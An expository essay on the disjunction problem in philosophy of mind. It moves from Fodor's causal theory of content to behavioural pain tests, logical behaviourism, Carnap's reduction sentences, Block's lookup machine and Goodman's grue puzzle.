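# The disjunction problem for behavioural and functional predicates

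## What the disjunction problem is

A disjunction is a description joined with "or", such as "brother or sister", "dog or fox", or "limps or cries out". Some disjunctions pick out one sort of thing, as "brother or sister" picks out siblings. Others only list unlike things together. The disjunction problem is how to tell these two kinds of disjunction apart.

The name comes from the philosophy of mind, where the problem concerns what thoughts are about. If a thought means whatever causes it, and several kinds of thing cause it, then it seems to mean all of them, joined by "or", and no thought can be false. Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) gave this argument its best-known form. A similar question comes up when people define a mental state by its signs. A researcher testing whether an animal is in pain may list several behaviours and count any one of them as enough. "Passes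 the test" is then a disjunctive predicate, a term that applies to whatever meets at least one condition on a list, and it is an open question whether everything that passes shares a single state.

### One symbol, several causes

The content of a mental state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct. For example, the belief that there is a dog in the garden is about a dog, and it is correct only if a dog is there. A state misrepresents when it occurs but its content is false, as when someone sees a fox in the garden at dusk and takes it for a dog. Any account of content has to allow for misrepresentation, since people often make such mistakes.

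Fodor wanted to fit content into the natural world, so he looked for a condition under which one thing represents another, stated without words for meaning, belief or intention. Resemblance is an old candidate, but it runs both ways, and a sitter resembles her portrait without representing it. Resemblance also fails to single out what is represented. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, give the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. It looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy, apparently because Judy played the right causal part in producing it. Causation therefore looks like a better candidate.

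The simplest version is what Fodor named the crude causal theory, the view that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. "Symbol" here covers any inner item that does the representing, perhaps the firing of a particular set of neurons. Call one such symbol X, and suppose that dogs set it off. Fodor states the difficulty with bare letters; Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, runs it with horses and cows, and Cummins, in the chapter *Covariance II*, with dogs and cats. For dogs and foxes it goes like this:

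1. Dogs cause X, and according to the theory that is why X means "dog".
2. One evening a fox, far off and in bad light, causes X too.
3. The natural thing to say is that X still means "dog", that the fox is no dog, and that the person has made a mistake.
4. But according to the theory X means whatever causes it, and foxes seen in this way cause it. So these foxes belong to the extension of X, which is everything to which X applies.
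5. X therefore means "dog or fox".
6. The animal in the field is a dog or a fox. The thought is true, and there was no mistake.

Anything else that causes X also becomes part of what X means, so each apparent error becomes a correct use of a symbol with a broader meaning. This happens even if dogs are by far the most common cause. The theory ties content to correlation, and as Fodor points out, a symbol with two kinds of cause correlates better with the pair than with either member. "Dog or fox" covers every occurrence of X, including those that "dog" leaves out. For a crude causal theorist, then, any reason to think that X misrepresents a fox is a better reason to think that we have misdescribed what X means.

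Cummins gives two replies to the objection that foxes do not *reliably* cause X. First, we can include the circumstances of the mistake in the description. A fox at that distance, at that angle and in that light does reliably cause X, or it would not have caused X that night. Second, some mistakes are systematic. If a person always mistakes shrews for mice, shrews set off their "mouse" symbol every time.

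It also matters little whether anyone has ever met a fox. Fodor takes causal theories to cover what *would* cause a symbol as well as what has caused it, and he cites a case from Fred Dretske, whose theory he was examining. Someone lives on a planet with two watery liquids, H2O and XYZ, but learns the concept of water only from samples of XYZ. Dretske holds that this person's belief that something is water is the belief that it is H2O or XYZ. If so, foxes can be part of what the symbol X means even if nobody has met one.

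A defender of the theory could perhaps accept that a particular symbol has a disjunctive meaning, since some concepts really are disjunctive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article grants that a person who confuses foxes with dogs close up and in good light may have no symbol for dogs, only one for members of the dog family. But a defender can hardly accept the same result for every symbol. Smoke means fire, and a certain kind of spots means measles, in a sense that philosophers call natural meaning. This sense leaves no room for falsehood, so if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles", by contrast, keeps its meaning when Colleen is well. Beliefs also keep their meaning when they are false, but the crude causal theory gives them only natural meaning, which would make false beliefs impossible.

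Cummins quotes a stricter version of the theory from Fodor's later work, in which a symbol expresses a property if, as a matter of natural law, "all and only" instances of that property cause the symbol. The "only" is a problem because foxes also cause X, and so is the "all", since many dogs never cause X in anybody.

### One test, several ways to pass

A hypothetical test for pain might count an animal as being in pain if it does at least one of four things: withdraws from a stimulus, guards a wound, learns to avoid a place where something happened to it, or puts up with something unpleasant to get a painkiller, such as crossing a cold, brightly lit chamber. We can tell which animals pass by watching them. The problem is determining whether the animals that pass share a state, and whether that state is pain.

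The test may be too broad, since withdrawal in particular requires very little. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) review the evidence on pain in fish and identify "red herrings", measures that researchers should not use to infer sentience because things without sentience show them too. Their comparison cases are plants and protozoa, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and humans in unaware states. These can approach and withdraw, and their reactions can change under painkillers. A severed spinal cord that pulls a leg away from a pinprick would pass the invented test on its first item. The argument assumes that nothing on Mason and Lavery's list feels anything. A reader who doubts this about protozoa will find that example less persuasive, but the assumption is much harder to reject for the spinal cord.

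The test may also be too narrow. An animal given a drug that paralyses its muscles but leaves its senses intact may feel everything when it is cut. It fails all four parts of the test because it cannot pull away, shield the wound, walk off or cross the chamber. Adding a fifth behaviour to the list would not solve the problem, because the paralysed animal could not perform that one either.

A test that is too broad fails the "only" condition in Fodor's formula, and one that is too narrow fails the "all" condition.

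Another fault, which is easier to miss, is that animals may pass for different reasons. Suppose four animals each pass on a different item. One withdraws by reflex. Another holds up its leg because a swollen joint will not bend. A third avoids a chamber where a loud noise frightened it, and the fourth works for the painkiller because the drug is pleasant in itself. All four could pass without feeling any pain.

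Mixture is more than an extreme case of breadth. A better test might admit only animals in a bad way, some of them sore, some frightened and some nauseous. It would exclude creatures that feel nothing, but a vet who found a treatment that works on the sore animals would learn very little about how to treat the frightened ones. A list can be free of outright false alarms and still fail to be projectible, meaning that the members already examined support no predictions about the rest. The verdict on many lists of this kind depends on what makes a grouping projectible, which philosophers have discussed at length.

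### How far the likeness goes

The two forms of the problem are connected because a test result is itself a signal with several possible causes. The result "pass" corresponds to the symbol X, pain to the dog, and a spinal reflex to the fox. If a critic objects that passes caused by the reflex are false positives, a defender can reply that the test was never a test for pain alone and that it detects pain-or-reflex without error. This reply is worthless as a defence of a pain test, but the pattern of passes and failures does not refute it. The defender eliminates the test's mistakes by widening what "pass" means, just as the crude causal theory does with X.

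Pain also has several effects, which further complicates the pain test. Mariano argues in *Double Disjunctivitis* that causal theories of content face trouble because one cause can have several effects, as well as the familiar problem that horses and cows may both cause the inner symbol "horse". A horse may cause the symbol "horse" on one occasion and "cow" on another, and a theory that relies only on causes has no basis for deciding which symbol stands for horses. With both problems combined, the theory can show at most that "horse"-or-"cow" means horse-or-cow. The pain test looks similar. Withdrawal, guarding, avoidance and giving up something valued are four possible signs of one state, and each is also a possible sign of other states. Strictly, the test establishes only that one of several behaviours occurred and that it had one of several causes.

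This analogy has a definite limit, because tests have designers. Fodor discusses the simpler case of a voltmeter, which may read zero when there is a voltage across its terminals if they have corroded. People take such a reading to be wrong, rather than taking it to mean "either there is no voltage or the terminals are corroded", which would be true. They are entitled to do this because they know what the instrument is for, and it has that purpose because somebody made it to serve it. The people who drew up the pain test can likewise say that they meant pain, and that a reflex pass is an error whatever the pattern of passes.

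A naturalistic theory of content cannot appeal to intentions, because they are among the things it has to explain. Fodor therefore rejects the suggestion that a symbol means one thing and not another because a teacher would have corrected the learner for the wrong uses, since this depends on what the teacher intends to reward. He also finds that without a purpose, there is often no basis for deciding which of several causes a thing represents. The diameter of a coin in his pocket varies with both his body heat and the air temperature, and he sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one and that the other merely interferes. Other things affect a thermometer too, but they count as interference because a thermometer is for measuring temperature.

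The designers' advantage is smaller than it sounds, though. Their intention settles what the test is meant to detect, but it does not ensure that the test detects it, or that the word "pain", as they use it, covers one state in a mammal, a fish and a crab. In the dog and fox case, nobody doubts that dogs are a kind of animal, and the puzzle is why X should stand for that kind in particular. The designers of the pain test know well enough what they wanted to find, but it is doubtful whether the animals that pass share a common state.

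### More than a problem about error

Many unwanted causes also trigger a symbol without producing a mistake. If someone is asked what kind of animal is named Fido, the question may well set off X. The person is correctly thinking of a dog, though none is present, yet the crude causal theory would include the question in the symbol's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use this case to show that the disjunction problem can arise without any false belief. Boghossian makes the same point with one thought leading to another. If musing about a platypus makes someone think of cows, the theory implies that "cow" means "cow or platypus-thought". Putnam, in the lecture *A Theory of Reference*, mentions pictures and statues of cats, plastic cats and a meow, all of which prompt people to say "cat" without misleading anyone.

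All sorts of things can bring a symbol to mind without changing its meaning, which Fodor came to call the robustness of meaning. In *Robustness without asymmetry*, Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) conclude that "there is no 'the disjunction problem'". They argue that the label covers a cluster of more or less related problems, and that philosophers should not assume without argument that one solution will cover them all. For example, a theory might deal with error by considering only circumstances in which nobody makes mistakes. That would take care of the fox at dusk but not the question about Fido, because thinking of an absent dog is not a mistake. Manfredi and Summerfield add that demanding a single solution can do harm, since it may lead people to reject a good answer to one problem for failing to answer the others.

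The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article sorts the unwanted causes of the symbol X into four kinds: look-alikes, such as the fox; prompts, such as the question about Fido; direct interference with the brain, such as a dose of LSD, electrodes or a tumour; and links in the causal chain between the dog and X. The last kind raises the distality problem. When a person sees a dog, the dog produces an image on the retina, and the image leads to X. The dog and the image are both causes of X, even when the person makes no mistake. Excluding mistakes therefore does not explain why X means "dog" rather than "retinal image of a dog" either.

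Similar cases arise for the pain test. An animal may avoid a chamber long after its wound has healed because it remembers past pain. Its memory is working properly, but a tester who takes the avoidance as a sign of present pain will be wrong. There is also a chain from the injury, through nociceptors (the nerve cells that respond to damage), to any pain that results. Mason and Lavery hold that nociceptors are necessary but not sufficient for pain, so a behaviour that reliably follows nociceptor firing may still not show whether the animal is in pain.

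## Defining a mental state by a list of behaviours

A tester who lists four signs of pain can allow that pain is something more than those signs. In the 1930s and 1940s, some philosophers used such lists to make a stronger claim, that talk about someone's mind is shorthand for talk about what that person's body does or would do. This view is usually called logical behaviourism, though its best-known defenders disagreed about what should go on the list and how to join the items.

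### Hempel's toothache and Ryle's dispositions

Carl Hempel was a logical positivist, one of a group who wanted every scientific statement to be publicly testable. In "The Logical Analysis of Psychology" (1935) he asked what would verify the sentence "Paul has a toothache". He listed five conditions: Paul weeps and makes certain gestures; when asked what the matter is, he says he has a toothache; a dentist finds a decayed tooth with exposed pulp; his blood pressure, digestion and reaction speed change in certain ways; and so do processes in his central nervous system. Hempel called this list partial, according to the University of Vermont's *Mini-Assignment for Hempel's "The Logical Analysis of Psychology"*. He took the sentence to be shorthand for the claim that all its test sentences are true.

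The word "all" makes Hempel's list conjunctive, meaning its items are joined by "and", whereas the items in the hypothetical pain test are joined by "or", which makes it disjunctive. Adding items makes a conjunctive list harder to satisfy and a disjunctive list easier. Hempel's list is therefore likely to miss some toothaches, such as Paul's if he lies when asked, while the pain test is likely to wrongly count things like the severed spinal cord as being in pain.

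Crawford argues in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that Hempel's list cannot have been an account of what "toothache" means to anyone who understands the word, although textbooks usually present it as one. The list includes changes in blood pressure, and people learn how toothache affects blood pressure from medicine, not from the meaning of the word. Hempel and his fellow positivist Rudolf Carnap counted one sentence as a "translation" of another if the "if and only if" sentence joining them was true, and a law of nature could be enough to make it true. In a letter of 1933, Carnap gave two translations of "N. has a visual image of a house". The first says that N.'s organism is in "the state of house-imagining", and is equivalent to the original sentence by logic alone. The second describes an electrochemical condition in N.'s body, which is connected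 with the image only by natural laws.

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, aimed at the everyday meaning of mental words. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he treated much of our talk about minds as talk about dispositions, which are tendencies to do certain things in certain circumstances. Glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Hardness shows itself in more ways, since a hard object resists bending, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts people who bump into it, and so on. Mental dispositions are more varied still. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), Ryle calls the ways they are exercised "indefinitely heterogeneous" and warns against expecting a disposition to show itself in one uniform way.

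In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett explains this with a bank balance. A bank statement sums up what the bank would do, such as honour payments up to a certain amount and hand out notes at a machine. It gives no facts about containers inside the building. Describing everything the bank would do would take an indefinitely large system of if-then statements.

Ryle's lists of behaviours are open-ended, and no finite set of items joined with "and" or "or" would complete one. This lets him count someone as vain who never boasts but is vain in other ways. It also means that readers must know how to continue a list after "and so on". They can continue the list for hardness because they already know what hardness is. If they continue the list for vanity in the same way, their grasp of the word determines which behaviours belong on the list, and the list doesn't explain why those behaviours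 belong together. Ryle could reply that people learn most words like this, from a few examples, and then carry on.

### Carnap's reduction sentences

Carnap worked out the logic of such terms more exactly in *Testability and Meaning*, starting with "soluble in water". He shows that we can't define a soluble thing as one that dissolves whenever it is put in water. Under that definition, a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water would wrongly count as soluble, because there was no time when it was put in water and failed to dissolve.

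Carnap's remedy is to bring the word in with what he calls a reduction sentence: if a thing is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. With C for the test condition, B for the behaviour, M for the term we are introducing, an arrow for "if ... then" and a double arrow for "if and only if", the form is:

C → (M ↔ B)

This sentence leaves the match undecided. We could force a decision with a definition, but both ways of doing so are arbitrary. If M means "C and B", everything untested lacks M, so if M is pain, an animal nobody has tested is not in pain. If M means "not C, or B", everything untested has M, and the same animal is in pain. Carnap thinks scientists want neither definition and would rather leave such cases open until they find another test.

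Adding tests has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Suppose that we introduce M with two reduction sentences:

1. C1 → (M ↔ B1)
2. C2 → (M ↔ B2)
3. Now take anything that meets both test conditions.
4. By the first sentence it has M if and only if it shows B1, and by the second it has M if and only if it shows B2.
5. So it shows B1 if and only if it shows B2. In symbols, (C1 and C2) → (B1 ↔ B2).

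The last line does not contain M. It makes a claim only about the two behaviours, and it is false if anything under both conditions shows B1 without B2. A single reduction sentence of this form cannot be false, because M had no earlier meaning and the sentence only lays down how to use it. Two of them together, however, can conflict with the facts. Carnap's example is the intensity of an electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in the conductor, the deviation of a magnetic needle or the amount of silver that the current separates out of a solution. Using one word for all these results assumes that the needle's deviation and the amount of silver vary together, which physicists had to find out by experiment. Crawford credits Hempel and the philosopher Arthur Pap with noticing that at least one sentence in such a set of definitions must be empirical rather than true by convention.

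We can try this on two items from the pain test. Let C1 be that a rat has a wounded foot and room to walk, and B1 that it guards the foot. Let C2 be that the rat can get a painkiller only by crossing a cold, brightly lit chamber, and B2 that it crosses. Suppose a researcher puts twenty wounded rats under both conditions. Eleven guard the foot and cross the chamber, four do neither, and five guard the foot but do not cross. The results for those five contradict the pair of sentences, and we can see this without knowing whether any rat is in pain. The researcher has to give up one of the tests, narrow its conditions, use two words instead of one, or stop treating the tests as exact.

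The disjunctive rule that any one item is enough avoids this result. Under this rule, the word "pain" applies if a rat guards its foot, and also if it crosses the chamber. The five rats pass on the first item, and nothing follows about the second. Rules that give only conditions for applying a word can never conflict, since none of them gives grounds for withholding it. But applying the word then no longer predicts anything beyond the list. If "in pain" means only that the rat did one thing or the other, then a rat that guards its foot gives us no reason to expect that it will cross for a painkiller. People who call both results "pain" usually do expect this, and they give the guarding rat the painkiller expecting it to help. In practice, they put the two tests under one word on the assumption that the tests agree.

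Carnap does eventually allow a disjunctive definition. If scientists keep adding tests until every case is settled, they can define M as "C1 and B1, or C2 and B2, or ...". The long disjunction then does no harm, because the tests do not contradict one another. However, this agreement means little where the tests never overlap. If one test suits only rats and another only crabs, no animal meets both test conditions, so the claim that the tests agree is true only because there can be no counterexample.

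Carnap fills such gaps by extending laws from known cases to new ones. Other pieces of wood do not dissolve, so it seems reasonable to decide that the match was insoluble too. We can extend what we know about pain in rats to crabs in the same way only if "pain" is projectible from one to the other, and we cannot tell from the reduction sentences whether it is.

### What a belief makes people do

In separate books published in 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised a problem for any attempt to finish the list. What a belief makes people do depends on what they want. Someone who believes there is a dog in the garden may go out if she wants to stroke it, lock the door if she is afraid of dogs, or do nothing if she doesn't care about them. A reduction sentence for the belief therefore has to mention her desires, as in "If she wants to stroke a dog, then she believes there is one in the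 garden if and only if she goes out."

The test condition now contains the mental word "wants". To remove it, we would need to define wanting to stroke a dog in terms of behaviour. But what that desire makes her do depends on where she believes the dogs are, so the definitions of the belief and the desire each depend on the other. The test condition must also include her believing that the door leads to the garden and having nothing more urgent to do. Speaks (2006) makes the general point in *Some objections to behaviorism* that it is hard to give a full behaviourist analysis of one mental property without appealing to others.

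The pain test has the same problem. One of the five rats may be in pain but stay out of the chamber because it fears the light more than it wants relief. We could restrict the test to rats that are not too frightened, but then we would be defining pain partly in terms of fear.

Even the names of the behaviours may imply mental states. The philosopher of mind Ned Block observes that the same series of motions can be throwing if it has one mental cause and a dance to get the ants off if it has another. Crawford similarly doubts that all the arm movements we call beckoning share any purely physical feature. "Guarding a wound" also describes more than a posture, since an animal with a swollen joint can hold up its leg without guarding anything.

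Ryle can accept most of this. As Crawford shows, Ryle's analyses are full of mental words, and he agreed that physics, chemistry and physiology cannot by themselves describe a person's thinking and purposive action. He wanted to show how mental words connect with action, which does not require eliminating them. But because his analyses use mental words, we cannot use them to test a creature without already knowing something about its mind.

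The objection is stronger against the positivists, because they did want a purely physical description. They could reply that future physiology may supply the missing conditions, but the account would then be much less about behaviour. Another possibility is to define belief, desire and other mental states together, by how they interact, as functional definitions do.

### People who never show pain

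Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* attacks a weak version of behaviourism, on which the meanings of mental words guarantee some connection between a mental state and behaviour. He imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They feel pain as we do and dislike it as much, but they never wince or cry out. They still say they are in pain when asked, so a behaviourist could cite these reports as the connection. Putnam then adds a second community, whose members never even admit to pain. To explain how anyone could know that they feel it, he supposes that scientists discover waves coming from human brains, learn to decode people's thoughts from them, and so find that these people are sometimes in pain.

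Putnam compares pain to polio. Doctors knew polio by its symptoms before they knew about the virus, but the word stood for the disease that normally causes the symptoms, and a patient can have the disease without showing them. Putnam holds that pain is likewise the usual cause of pain behaviour. Crawford points out that Carnap had said much the same in 1938. Carnap noted that a person with strong self-control may hide the signs of anger, and held that anger is no more identical with angry movements than an electric charge is with the attraction of other bodies. This is a good reason to doubt that Putnam's argument refutes the positivists, though the argument does count against the view that behaviour is part of what "pain" means.

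A behaviourist may answer that the super-spartans still have the right dispositions, because they would scream if they stopped wanting to hide their pain. That is probably true, but the condition mentions what they want, so the reply is open to Chisholm and Geach's objection.

A better reply is that scientists would have to learn to read the brain waves from people whose thoughts they could check in some other way, presumably by what those people said and did. If so, pain can occur without pain behaviour in one person or one odd community, but we can detect it there only by relying on cases where the two go together. The behaviourist can therefore claim a link between pain and behaviour in ordinary cases, but this is much weaker than a definition of pain in terms of behaviour.

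### A machine that looks up its replies

Putnam's people have the state without the behaviour, and Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine with the behaviour but, he argues, without the state. His starting point is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms for a fixed period. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Suppose that someone turns this into a definition and holds that to be intelligent is to be able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block's machine meets the definition as follows:

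1. Its programmers fix the length of the conversation, say at an hour. They list every conversation that could be typed in that time and keep the ones in which one party replies sensibly throughout.
2. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the reply that comes next.
3. When the judge types again, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far, and it continues in this way until the hour is over.

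The machine's replies are as good as a person's, but it only looks them up. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He calls the second claim psychologism.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because fifty keys and ten thousand keystrokes allow 50^10,000 possible strings. That number has about 17,000 digits, whereas common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80. The definition still fails, because a definition of intelligence should apply to any machine we can describe without contradiction, and Block's is simple to describe.

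Behaviourists have a better objection based on the time limit. The machine runs out of replies after an hour, so they could require the ability to talk for longer. But Block can extend the list to cover any finite period, and requiring an endless conversation would exclude people too.

One can also accept the machine as intelligent. Block describes defenders of functionalism who say something similar about a friend whose head turns out to contain a crowd of tiny agents running his body. On their view, inner differences that don't affect actual or potential behaviour are irrelevant to intelligence. This view is consistent, and Block can argue against it only by appealing to how unintelligent looking things up seems. His argument therefore depends on a judgement about the case, and is persuasive mainly because many people share that judgement.

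### Dispositional stereotypes

Eric Schwitzgebel has revived the dispositional approach without requiring a strict definition. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he argues that believing something is just being disposed to do and experience certain kinds of things. He calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. The stereotype for believing that there is a dog in the garden might include dispositions to answer "yes" when asked whether there is one, to feel surprised on finding the garden empty, and to conclude that the cat should stay indoors. According to *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2013), a person has an attitude mainly by matching its stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". The list of dispositions is open-ended, and a person can have the belief while lacking some of them.

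Schwitzgebel's account suits people who half-believe something. A man may pick out a former neighbour's name from a list but be unable to recall it when asked. Under a strict definition, he either knows the name or doesn't, while Schwitzgebel can say that he matches the stereotype only in some respects. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, identifies such in-between cases as Schwitzgebel's main argument for his view.

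He can also use the stereotypes to answer Chisholm and Geach. He is not trying to eliminate mental words, so his dispositions can mention desires. The super-spartans are harder for him to handle. He could say that they match the part of a stereotype that concerns experience. But his account is about attitudes such as belief, and an account of pain that includes the feeling of pain assumes what the list was supposed to define.

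Block's machine behaves like a believer, but if it experiences nothing, it lacks much of the stereotype. Schwitzgebel can therefore deny that it believes anything without agreeing that its inner workings disqualify it. In his blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he thinks that if aliens behaved and experienced things almost exactly as we do, but had a very different inner architecture, we should still say that they have beliefs.

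The weak point is the word "appropriate". The stereotypes typically come from folk psychology, so a cluster may reflect only what people are used to seeing together. That may be enough for describing one another in daily life, but for a test on fish or crabs we also need some reason to think that the dispositions belong together in an animal very unlike us. Moore contrasts Schwitzgebel's view with "deep" accounts, which identify a belief with the underlying cause of the pattern. On a deep account, the dispositions are effects of the belief, and a creature could match the pattern through some other cause without having the belief.

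### What the objections do to evidence

A single coherent counterexample refutes a definition, even if it could never happen. A test used only as evidence can still be useful despite many counterexamples, because its strength depends on how often they occur. Suppose 80 percent of wounded animals in pain guard the wound, and 10 percent of those not in pain do too. Guarding is then eight times as likely with pain as without it. If we start with even odds that a wounded animal is in pain, seeing it guard the wound should raise our confidence to about 89 percent. This figure hardly changes if one in every hundred animals in pain is a super-spartan, which feels pain but never shows it.

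Super-spartans would matter more if hiding pain were widespread, mainly as a reason to distrust negative results. On the original figures, an animal that does not guard its wound has about an 18 percent chance of being in pain. If half of the animals in pain that would have guarded their wounds hid their pain instead, that chance would rise to 40 percent. The chance for an animal that does guard would fall only from 89 to 80 percent.

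Block's machine matters even less if the Turing test is treated as evidence of intelligence, since the machine is too large to exist. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes the philosopher James Moor's proposal to read the test this way. A pass would be good evidence of intelligence, later failures could count against it, and nobody would have to call the look-up machine intelligent. Smaller systems that store replies to common questions are a concern, however, because they can exist and they raise the rate of false passes. How much they raise it depends on how far the judge departs from the questions their builders expected.

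The five rats that guarded a foot but did not cross the chamber refuted a pair of exact reduction sentences. If the two behaviours are treated only as evidence of pain, these rats simply have mixed results. Suppose that 30 percent of rats in pain stay out of the chamber, against 90 percent of those not in pain. Staying out then divides the odds of pain by three, and a rat that guards its foot but stays out has about a 73 percent chance of being in pain. This calculation assumes that the two test results are independent among rats in pain and among rats not in pain. That could easily be false if fear makes a rat both hold its foot up and avoid the light. Chisholm and Geach's point therefore matters for evidence too, because error rates measured in calm rats may be wrong for frightened ones.

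## What makes a grouping gerrymandered

The error rates in these calculations come from animals that researchers have already watched. To apply them to other animals, we have to assume that animals in pain form one group, so that what we learn from some of them holds for the rest. That assumption fails if the group is gerrymandered, meaning that its members share nothing that supports explanation or prediction. Philosophers have proposed several ways to recognise such a grouping, though the most obvious one, looking for the word "or", doesn't work.

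### Green, grue and the word "or"

Anyone can remove an "or" from a definition by inventing a word. In *Definitions*, Kingsbury and McKeown-Green introduce "parsket" for anything that is either a parsnip or a basket. Parskets now share a name, but they still have little else in common. Using "and" doesn't guarantee a good grouping either. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green call a thing "heagly" if it is both heavy and ugly, and there is no obvious reason to study heagly things. They also discuss the philosopher Vladislav Tatarkiewicz's definition of art, which says that a work of art must reproduce things, construct forms or express experiences, and must be able to evoke delight, emotion or shock. This definition has the form "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", so its two apparent requirements expand into nine different ways of being art.

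A useful category can also cover a long list of cases. Van Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural kinds and dispositions*, quote a description of fragility on which a fragile object may shatter, crack or splinter when someone drops, strikes or compresses it. The full list would be longer, but fragility still supports predictions, since a vase that cracks when struck will probably break when dropped.

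One might reply that these are tricks of wording, and that a good category would turn out to be free of "or" once we defined it in basic terms. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) why this reply fails. Pick a future time t, say the start of 2030, and define two new words:

- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
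- A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

An object does not have to change colour to stay grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue, and it stays green after 2030. Chow quotes a later note in which Goodman corrects the common misreading that grue things must change colour.

The puzzle then runs as follows:

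1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All of these examinations took place before t, so every one of these emeralds is also grue.
3. If observed instances support a generalisation, the emeralds support "all emeralds are green". They support "all emeralds are grue" just as well.
4. Now consider an emerald that nobody digs up until after t. According to the first generalisation it is green, and according to the second it is blue.

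The same observations therefore support opposite predictions. Everyone expects the new emerald to be green, so "green" must be projectible and "grue" not, and the difficulty is to say why. It is tempting to answer that "grue" is a disjunctive predicate with a date in it, while "green" is simple. But suppose that some people learned "grue" and "bleen" first. They would have to define our word like this:

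- A thing is *green* if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.

Grammatical form can't separate good groupings from bad ones, because whether a predicate contains an "or" depends on which words we start from. People who start from "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before a certain date, or bleen after it", so for them "green" is the disjunctive word with a date in it. Substituting the definitions of "grue" and "bleen" shows that this definition is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that mentioning a time doesn't disqualify a concept, because cosmologists can make good use of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang".

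The puzzle has a more realistic counterpart in the study of pain. Suppose we know that the rats that guard their wounds are in pain. An animal is in "spine-pain" if it has a backbone and is in pain, or if it has no backbone and reacts to damage without feeling anything. Every rat that supports "animals that guard wounds are in pain" also supports "animals that guard wounds are in spine-pain", but the first generalisation implies that crabs that guard wounds are in pain, while the second implies that they feel nothing. Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds after 2030, but plenty of sensible people suspect that crabs feel nothing, so we can't dismiss "spine-pain" just because it sounds contrived. It would help to have a criterion for whether a grouping is gerrymandered.

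### Past use and likeness

Goodman's own criterion is entrenchment. A predicate is entrenched to the degree that people have used it, or another predicate with the same extension, to make predictions about new cases. When two generalisations fit all the evidence but make conflicting predictions about new cases, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates. People have made countless predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue", so we should expect new emeralds to be green.

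Goodman's rule ranks predicates by their historical record of use. "Pain" has a much stronger record than "spine-pain", so under the rule we should expect pain in crabs that guard their wounds. This inference seems hasty, because people built up the record for "pain" almost entirely on humans and familiar mammals, and it's doubtful that their habits are much evidence about crabs. The phrase "meets at least one of the four conditions on the pain test" has hardly any record. "Pain" is therefore better entrenched than the list, but that doesn't settle whether the list picks out pain.

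Habits of classification can also be bad. People once counted whales as fish, and they had used the word "fish" for a very long time. Goodman can deal with this case because his rule only chooses between generalisations that have no known counterexamples, and anatomists found counterexamples to "all fish have gills" when they looked inside whales. But until counterexamples are found, the predictions people should make under his rule depend on their history of word use. If our ancestors had always sorted stones into grue and bleen, we should expect blue emeralds. Goodman accepts this because he thinks entrenchment makes a category right. Readers who think emeralds would stay green whatever words people used will want a criterion that depends more on the things being grouped.

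In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) appeals to similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. Things that are alike in this way form a kind, and a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the members of a kind. On this view, it no longer matters how anyone defines "green", because projectibility depends on how much the things themselves resemble one another.

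On Quine's view, the negation of a projectible predicate usually isn't projectible. Ravens are a kind, but non-ravens include teapots and rivers. Even if the animals that pass the pain test were all alike, those that fail it might be comfortable, paralysed, unconscious or dead, and a result that holds for some of them may not hold for the rest. Quine allows exceptions where the negation is limited to a narrow group, as with "male human" and "non-male human", which are both projectible. So "rats that fail the test" may be a reasonable group to study even if "animals that fail the test" is not.

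Quine also uses kinds to classify things that nobody has tested. He holds that something that never gets into water can count as soluble if it is of the same kind as things that did or will dissolve, which is roughly how Carnap decided that the burned match was insoluble. Van Rooij and Schulz develop this into a general account of dispositions. A mushroom that nobody has eaten is edible because it is a chanterelle, and eating chanterelles doesn't kill people. This explains why the mushroom counts as edible, but it doesn't show that all edible things are of one kind, and bread and chanterelles plainly aren't. Likewise, an animal's kind might explain why it guards wounds, but we still wouldn't know whether the animals that guard wounds have anything else in common.

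Similarity is hard to use as a mark because things are alike in some respects and unlike in others. If we compare movements, a leg that a severed spinal cord pulls back from a pin is very like the leg of a rat in pain. If we compare nervous systems, we exclude the severed cord, but we may also exclude the crab. To judge the pain test, we have to choose the respects that matter for pain, and if we already knew those, we would hardly need the mark. Quine himself doubted the scientific standing of a general notion of similarity. He expected each science to replace it eventually with its own measures, as chemists can compare substances by their molecules.

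Slater and Borghini, in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, imagine a factory that stamps out perfect copies of something. They deny that perfect similarity alone makes the copies a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in nature and isn't merely convenient for us. This objection matters less for our question, because someone who weighs one copy knows what the others weigh. The copies are therefore projectible in that respect, whether or not they are a natural kind.

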